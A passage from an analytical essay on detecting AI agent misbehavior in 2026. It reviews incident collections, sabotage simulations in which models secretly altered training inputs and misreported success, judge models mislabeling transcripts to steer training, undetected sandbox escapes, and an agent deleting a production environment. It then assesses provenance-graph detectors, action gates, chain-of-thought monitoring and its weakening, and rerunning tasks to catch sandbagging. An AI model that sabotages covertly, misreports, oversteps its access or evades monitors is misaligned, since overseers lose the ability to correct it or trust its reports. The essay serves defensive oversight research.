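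Users also publish cases themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected about 3.39 million posts on X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. A second scored the evidence in each report out of nine, and the researchers kept those that scored at least five. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 to 319, while possible reports rose only 1.7-fold.

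The 698 incidents include misaligned behavior that an AI system made no effort to hide, so not all of them are cases of scheming. Of the total, 516 received the minimum score of five, none scored nine, and only one scored eight. In that case, a volunteer who maintained a widely used Python library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article shaming him. Publishing the article both harmed him and revealed the agent's behavior.

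The researchers checked their scoring on 52 posts, where the model's scores matched the human consensus at least as closely as the two human reviewers' scores matched each other. Some screenshots may still be fake or misleading. The increase could also partly reflect wider use of AI agents, which would produce more incidents even if the agents behaved no worse. The main limitation for questions about order is that somebody has to notice the behavior and post about it, so a harmful change that looks like ordinary work is unlikely to appear.

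Researchers can use experiments to look for behavior that users would miss, but the available experiments also have weaknesses. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control in threat models. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered it fully and would apply outside the experiment, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

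They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Six of the eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, received the same rating. The evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned slightly against it. No study gave strong evidence on whether its results would apply in the real world.

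Uuk and colleagues covered only models available up to mid-2025, so their ratings are weak evidence about the systems involved in the 2026 break-ins. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking results. They rated each property separately and did not model how the properties combine, so the review provides no evidence that an AI system must acquire them in any particular order.

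### Simulations with most of the steps already done

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would secretly change code in a simulated AI company. The model under test was the main research agent on a project to train away another model's capacity for introspection. The researchers wrote its history, which included objections that the project lead had overruled. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to classify the results.

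Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it altered an input so that the training removed nothing, reported that the job had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized change once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.

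Gemini's behavior in that run followed a recognizable order. It read the project's messages, found an opportunity, changed the input and covered it up. But any agent joining the project would have had to read those messages, and Gemini's access came with the job. The clearest warning was the earlier objections, which the researchers had supplied. A real model planning to interfere in secret would do better not to object first.

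A second experiment involved almost no steps. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, they told the models in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behavior in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 trials. When they instead told it that developers would train against transcripts labeled "compliant", its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

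The prompt gave the judge the transcript, the power to affect training and a reason to misuse that power all at once, so the judge didn't have to scout, gain access or wait for an opportunity. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model often declined to give either label. A developer could catch the wrong labels by checking them against the transcripts, but would have no earlier stage to watch.

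These simulations show that a model can misbehave in this way, but they don't measure how often models do so in real work. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models. The labeling test used refusals over AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models tend to care about, so judge models from other companies might have had less reason to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether its suspicion made a difference.

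### The problem of patient strategies

Records of detected incidents overrepresent obvious misbehavior because it is easier to catch. Suppose half of all incidents are obvious and have an 80% chance of being detected, while the other half are subtle and have a 5% chance. About 94% of recorded incidents would then be obvious. A reader who took the record as a fair sample would conclude that subtle misbehavior is rare, even though it makes up half of all incidents.

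Because of this bias, no one can use these collections to estimate how often AI agents skip steps, or which steps they skip most. The collections still show that agents can skip steps. In several well-documented cases, an agent attacked someone else without first breaking out of its sandbox, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that every agent must break out first.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is useful evidence about impulsive behavior but weaker evidence about patient strategies, because an agent waiting for a good opportunity might not have taken any egregious action yet.

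The absence of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that the search for them was likely to find them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a deployed model is following a patient plan. If such a plan would have had a 5% chance of coming to light by now, seeing no sign of one should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%. If it would have had a 95% chance, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%.

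The incidents were also short. Each run in Anthropic's four cases involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the activity AISI found lasted at most four days. Neither set of cases shows whether a model could pursue a hidden aim for months, through new sessions and retraining, without revealing it.

Anthropic has argued that it would probably get warning from clumsier failures before a model could manage such a patient strategy. The events of 2026 partly support this, since models misbehaved clumsily and people eventually found out. But the January break-in went unnoticed until August, and by then Anthropic had released more capable models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would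 help more with incidents that companies find but don't publish than with those that nobody detects.

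## Detection that does not depend on order

Most of the break-ins of 2026 left long, readable logs, but people discovered the break-ins only later, when they searched old transcripts. To catch the next one sooner, a defender can't rely on seeing scouting followed by theft, because the agent may do neither. But the agent still has to cause the harm somehow, which gives the defender other things to look for.

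### Following causes instead of phases

An operating system can record every time a program starts another program, reads a file or opens a network connection. A provenance graph uses this record to show what affected what. Programs, files and connections are the nodes, and each event is an arrow between two of them. *ProHunter* (2026), which describes a system for finding intruders in such graphs, defines an event by its subject, its object, an operation such as "read", and a time.

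Two events can be weeks apart in the log but only a few arrows apart in the graph. An analyst who finds a stolen file can follow the arrows back to the program that read it, and then to whatever started that program, without assuming the attacker followed any schedule.

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector built on this idea. Its main example is a staged attack on the web server program Nginx, part of a research exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The attacker sent hostile data to the server, took over the running program in memory and gained administrator rights. The attacker then read the password files, copied their contents to a temporary file, sent that file out and deleted it. The break-in left no downloaded file to scan, and the hostile code ran inside a program that belonged on the machine.

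HOLMES handles an attack like this in four steps:

1. It reads audit logs from many computers and builds a provenance graph in memory.
2. It compares events with a list of rules based on ATT&CK. Most rules describe a single event plus some conditions on what led to it. Starting a command shell, for example, matches a rule only if the graph connects it to an earlier compromise.
3. It joins the matched events into a much smaller graph, leaving out weak connections and events that are common in normal use.
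4. It scores the smaller graph and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold.

The third step prevents many false alarms. For instance, Nginx writes to an error log, and an administrator may later open that log with an ordinary program. A path of arrows connects the two programs, but an attacker who controls Nginx doesn't automatically control the administrator's program. HOLMES therefore counts how many programs the attacker would have to take over separately to control the whole path. The count is one for a program that Nginx started and two for the administrator's program, so HOLMES can treat the connection to the administrator's program as weaker.

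HOLMES also learns how much data normally moves between a program and a file. For example, Nginx reads the password file once at startup. If HOLMES ignored all such reads, a hijacked Nginx could read the file again unnoticed, so HOLMES ignores only the usual number of bytes.

For the score, HOLMES sorts the matched events into seven stages and takes the most severe event in each. A low-severity event counts as 2, medium as 6, high as 8 and critical as 10, while an empty stage counts as 1. HOLMES then multiplies the seven numbers, with adjustable weights. If all the weights are one, the Nginx attack scores

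6 × 2 × 8 × 8 × 1 × 8 × 6 = 36,864

In one test, HOLMES reduced about three million events from five days of logs to 86 suspicious steps. Milajerdi and colleagues tested it on nine attack scenarios and then ran it live for two weeks. They report that it clearly separated attacks from normal activity. They used the earlier evaluation to choose the alarm threshold, so the live run is the better test.

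### Where the phases come back

The score is a product, so it depends on the number of stages in the attack but not their order. A single critical event scores only 10, so a threshold high enough to filter out everyday noise will probably miss an attack that needs only one step.

Milajerdi and colleagues make the bigger assumption that the system starts out clean and the attack comes from outside. Nearly all their rules for later stages require an earlier "initial compromise", which typically begins with data from an untrusted internet address. A spy like Robert Hanssen, who read files through his job, might never meet that condition. An AI agent that works only from its employer's instructions and files might not either.

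An agent that browses the web would cause the opposite problem. It constantly reads untrusted data, so almost anything it does afterward could look like part of an attack, and the noise filter might learn to discard most of it. A defender could rewrite the rules to treat every agent as compromised from the start. Those rules would fit the threat better, but they would drop a condition that HOLMES uses to limit false alarms.

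Many newer detectors rely less on hand-written rules. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a shift toward features that software learns from the logs. *APT-MCL* (2026) describes a recent detector that takes the provenance graph of a single machine and tries to label each process as malicious or benign, whatever mix of tactics the attacker uses. The detector doesn't need a chain of stages, but it still needs malicious processes to behave distinctively, and it needs logs that the attacker can't alter.

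Detectors of this kind are improving at the task they were built for. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports higher detection rates and fewer false alarms than leading earlier systems on six benchmark datasets. But these results are weak evidence that such detectors would work on AI agents, because an agent's harmful commands can come from the same process and account as its useful ones.

For AI agents, causal tracing is probably most useful after someone has found one bad action. The graph can then show which document or earlier agent led to it, and which other agents used the same file or account. This requires the company to log the agents' instructions and memory as well as their files.

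### Guarding what can't be undone

A defender can also ignore the history and put a gate on the harmful action itself. The gate holds a proposed action until a rule, a monitor or a person allows or refuses it. The best places for gates are at cut points and before irreversible actions.

Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident from December 2025 in which AWS, Amazon's cloud company, gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the production environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. An alarm for scouting or stolen credentials would not have helped, but a rule that only a person can approve such a deletion should have stopped it, whatever the agent's motive.

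Gates slow an agent down because it must wait for each check. If an agent takes 1,000 actions during a task and each check takes five seconds, checking every action in advance adds 83 minutes. If only ten of the actions are irreversible, checking just those ten in advance adds 50 seconds, and a monitor can review the rest afterward.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward can work fairly well. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarizes a UK AISI experiment in which one team tried to get an agent's malicious side tasks past a monitor while another team improved the monitor. After three rounds, the monitor missed 6% of attacks in a held-out test at a 1% false alarm rate, down from 67% for the first version. That false alarm rate would still overwhelm reviewers if real attacks were rare. A late alarm is also only enough when the company can undo the damage, as with a change it can roll back, and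 not when data has already left its systems.

A gate can fail because the company forgot to list an action, or because several reversible actions add up to something irreversible. It can also fail because the person reviewing requests makes a mistake. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, people review the agents' work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. They argue that defenders should therefore watch how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. One way would be to occasionally add an obviously bad request to the queue and see whether anyone approves it.

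After the July incident in its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October 1 it had resumed most of its testing. The restrictions on internet access work even if nobody recognizes an attack in progress, and the monitoring gives staff a chance to catch an attack if the restrictions fail.

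Monitors that see only actions may be getting less reliable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an AISI test in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version of the test, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

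The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex operations. This fits the expectation that an attack is more likely to be caught when there are more chances to detect it, and it is a good reason to make a sandbox hard to escape even if it can't be made perfect.

### Reading the plan before the act

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this text for signs that the agent intends to do something harmful, and stop the agent before it acts. The monitor doesn't need to see scouting or any other outward stage.

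This still detects misbehavior at one stage, planning. It works only if the agent needs to plan and the plan appears in text that the monitor can understand. An agent that does harm by habit or by mistake may never write down anything alarming.

The method works well when those requirements hold. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors given only the reasoning did significantly better than those given only the actions and final answers. Agents also tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend investing in the method but warn that it misses some misbehavior and may be fragile.

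Hard tasks make a model's plans easier to monitor, because a model that can't work out a plan silently has to write down at least some of it. METR (2025) discusses a Google DeepMind study which found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. In one experiment, models had to solve a hard science question while making their reasoning appear to be about a different subject, and they struggled to fool the monitor.

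But models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous best was about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar estimate for a broader set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same research group had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Forty minutes is far too short to plan a covert campaign lasting months, but it is long enough for many harmful acts. The models that mislabeled transcripts to influence another model's training had to make only one judgment at a time.

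Models have also become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI similarly says that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It found no evidence that the model hides messages inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

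Developers can make this worse by accident. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the October report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analyzed a small training run that penalized the model's written reasoning. By the end, the model used words related to cheating 61% less often. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

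If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 at the end, and the unmentioned ones would have increased from 112 to about 459. The number that a monitor could read about would have fallen from 888 to about 801. A developer looking only at the reasoning would have seen a small improvement while the behavior got worse.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The runs were small and didn't feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The direction isn't surprising, though. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes an earlier OpenAI experiment in which researchers punished a model for openly planning to cheat, and it learned to cheat in ways its monitors missed.

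UK AISI warned in May that oversight depends on features of today's models that may not last. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, summarizes that work, which drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. For example, future models might reason inside their internal states or store memories in a form people can't read. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found that some of the features that oversight depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

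In its May report, UK AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked for the models of the time, but warned that some losses of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the relevant properties. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. The test that revealed this didn't exist when the model came out. The same model hid its sabotage in 11 of 20 simulated runs.

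The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough if the reasoning became unreadable. That might be enough for obviously harmful actions, such as copying a password file. For a subtly bad piece of research, the reasoning may be the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports new research suggesting that monitoring can fail in those cases. METR has also tested a developer's monitoring from the inside, through a researcher embedded at the company.

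### Checking the finished work

An agent that sandbags in real work may take no forbidden action and write no suspicious plan, so the defender's main recourse is to check its output. A person or another AI system repeats the task without seeing the agent's answer, then compares the results. This comparison doesn't depend on when or how the agent went wrong.

Randomly repeating a modest share of an agent's tasks can catch deliberate errors. If an agent corrupts 2% of 1,000 results, a checker who repeats 50 of the tasks has about a 64% chance of including at least one corrupted result. Repeating 150 raises the chance to about 95%. The agent must not know which tasks the checker will repeat, and the checker has to recognize the error.

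A small loss of quality across all the work is harder to find. The earlier example, with a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, needed 12,800 cases in each of two unrelated groups. Repeating the same tasks helps a lot, because a hard task is hard for both workers and that difference cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between their scores on the same task, the number of tasks needed is

12,800 × (1 − ρ)

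With a correlation of 0.9, the company would need 1,280 tasks done twice. That is a tenth as many, but still expensive if each task takes a week of research.

The comparison also needs a second worker who is as capable as the agent at full effort and isn't holding back. A weaker worker can't reveal what the agent left undone, and a second copy of the same model might hold back by the same amount, which would leave no difference to detect. In open-ended research, two honest experts can disagree about which experiment to run, so a difference between their choices is only weak evidence that the agent held back.

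In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Jordan Taylor of the institute says that misbehavior is usually much harder to catch when the model isn't aware of it, and he counts some of the hardest sandbagging cases among these. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about models that lack motivation. Repeating the work has an advantage here over questioning the model or reading its reasoning, because the result is poor whether or not the model is aware of its misbehavior.

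Reviewers should examine the data and code as well as the agent's summary. In another set of tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to have this problem.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest comparing what a system reports to its operators with what its actions show. The experts they interviewed thought the most useful signs in its output were doing far more than the task required and using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. These are good signs of an agent that oversteps, but they are nearly the opposite of sandbagging, in which the agent does less than it could.

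Repeating every task would cancel most of the savings from using AI. A company could concentrate on results that inform important decisions, such as whether to release a model, and wait for the second answer before acting. It could check a small random sample of routine work.

### Adding up weak signs

Some signs of misbehavior are weak evidence in one session but strong evidence across many. To use them, a defender needs to score each session and link sessions that might belong together, for example because they share an account, file, network address or target. The defender then adds up the evidence for each linked group and investigates the groups with the highest totals.

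In July, agents in UK AISI's tests reused accounts that an earlier agent had created, so a search by account could have linked the agents. AISI lists communication between agents as one of four places to look for misbehavior, along with a model's internal activity, its reasoning and its actions. Current systems mostly communicate in text, but if they start sharing memories in a form that people can't read, their communication will be harder to monitor.

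Pooling evidence across organizations extends the search, but it can easily mislead if companies report only what they find. Take the earlier warning sign, which appears in 10% of sessions with well-behaved agents and 30% with misbehaving ones. Suppose eight companies each check one session and report the sign. If the sessions are independent, the combined evidence favors misbehavior by a factor of 3⁸, or 6,561. But if 80 companies checked and the other 72 saw nothing, eight reports is the number expected from well-behaved agents. Companies therefore have to report how often they looked and found nothing, which few will do unless asked.

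The reports may not be independent either. One software update could produce the same harmless oddity at all eight companies.

Organizations may be legally unable to share transcripts, which contain customers' personal information and companies' secrets. An organization could instead share a coded account name, a time and the type of warning sign, and keep the transcript. Whoever pools these records could then spot a pattern, but would have to ask each company what it meant.

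### Watching from outside

Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry. Their proposal relies on open-source intelligence, which is information available without privileged access. They interviewed 14 experts, used the Diamond Model to profile an AI system as if it were an intruder, and listed 12 traces it might leave. The table gives their ratings for seven of these traces and adds whether each depends on order.

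| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Does it depend on order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users share, showing manipulation or disobedience | High | High | No, but a user has to notice |
| Doing far more than the task needs, or using great skill for a trivial goal | High | High | No |
| Traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High | Only on a prerequisite, since the agent needs a model to think with |
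| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is really doing | Medium | High | No |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other computers | Low, or high with regulators' access | High | Yes, if the warning is to come before the harm |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Yes, if the drift has to show up before serious harm |
| Constant activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | No |

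Bollinger and colleagues consider the traffic to model providers the most reliable place to look. A frontier-level agent needs computing power for every step of its reasoning, and a few cloud companies supply most of that power. This traffic is therefore close to a cut point, a point that every route must pass through, regardless of what the agent did beforehand. They accept that an agent running on its own hardware can avoid it.

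It also helps less with the threat they consider more urgent, a properly deployed agent that oversteps. Such an agent is supposed to contact its provider, so its traffic looks normal. For this threat, the better traces are the agent's outputs and the institution's own records, which are available even if there was no break-in or other early stage.

Bollinger and colleagues say that outsiders can pursue their main methods without developers' cooperation. They also say that cloud providers hold much of the relevant information and that many of the most informative traces are private. Outsiders can probably start with shared conversations, but they would need the providers' help to go much beyond those.

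They still imply an order when they describe recorded misbehavior as a "precursor" of loss of control and hope to give early warning. Mild incidents may well come first, but the list of traces doesn't guarantee it. They also say that nobody has validated their methods against a real incident. They published in June 2026, a month before the first of that summer's break-ins became public.

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels depend more on order, because they give early warning only if misbehavior spreads gradually. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define level 2 as isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behavior. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more warning signs in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.

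The AISI case from July is hard to assign to one level. It happened during an evaluation, which suggests level 1, for behavior seen only in research. But an agent acted against real people and then hid what it had done, which seems closer to level 4. Two ratings, one for where the behavior occurred and one for how serious it was, would describe the case better.

The scale can also show a low level because the misbehavior is well hidden, and some of its higher levels include harm that has already happened. It could still help a government and a company agree on what they have seen so far, but a defender shouldn't wait for level 3 before protecting something that a single action could destroy.

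### Sharing out the reviewers' time

All these methods need time from the same reviewers. A company with 200 hours of expert review a month, for example, might need 50 hours to judge 300 irreversible actions at ten minutes each and 80 hours to repeat ten research tasks at eight hours each. That leaves 70 hours, enough to review 420 alerts at ten minutes each. If the company runs a million sessions a month, its monitors can flag only about one session in 2,400.

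AI reviewers can check more work on the same budget, and most companies with many agents will need them. But they bring back the problem of shared blind spots, particularly if the reviewer and the agent are versions of the same model, so people still have to check some of the reviewers' decisions.

Keeping logs for longer makes late detection possible, but it also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic found the January break-in seven months later because it still had the transcript. A company that deletes transcripts after 90 days would have had nothing to search. To limit the loss of privacy, a company could keep logs of agents with access to important systems for longer than logs of ordinary conversations, and restrict who can read them.

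The budget also changes as agents take on more work. If the number of irreversible actions doubles, the gate takes another 50 hours a month. The company then has to hire someone, stop reading 300 of its 420 alerts, or stop repeating seven of its ten research tasks. Cutting the research checks would probably cause the fewest complaints, because nobody would see an alarm go unanswered, but it would remove the main protection against sandbagging.
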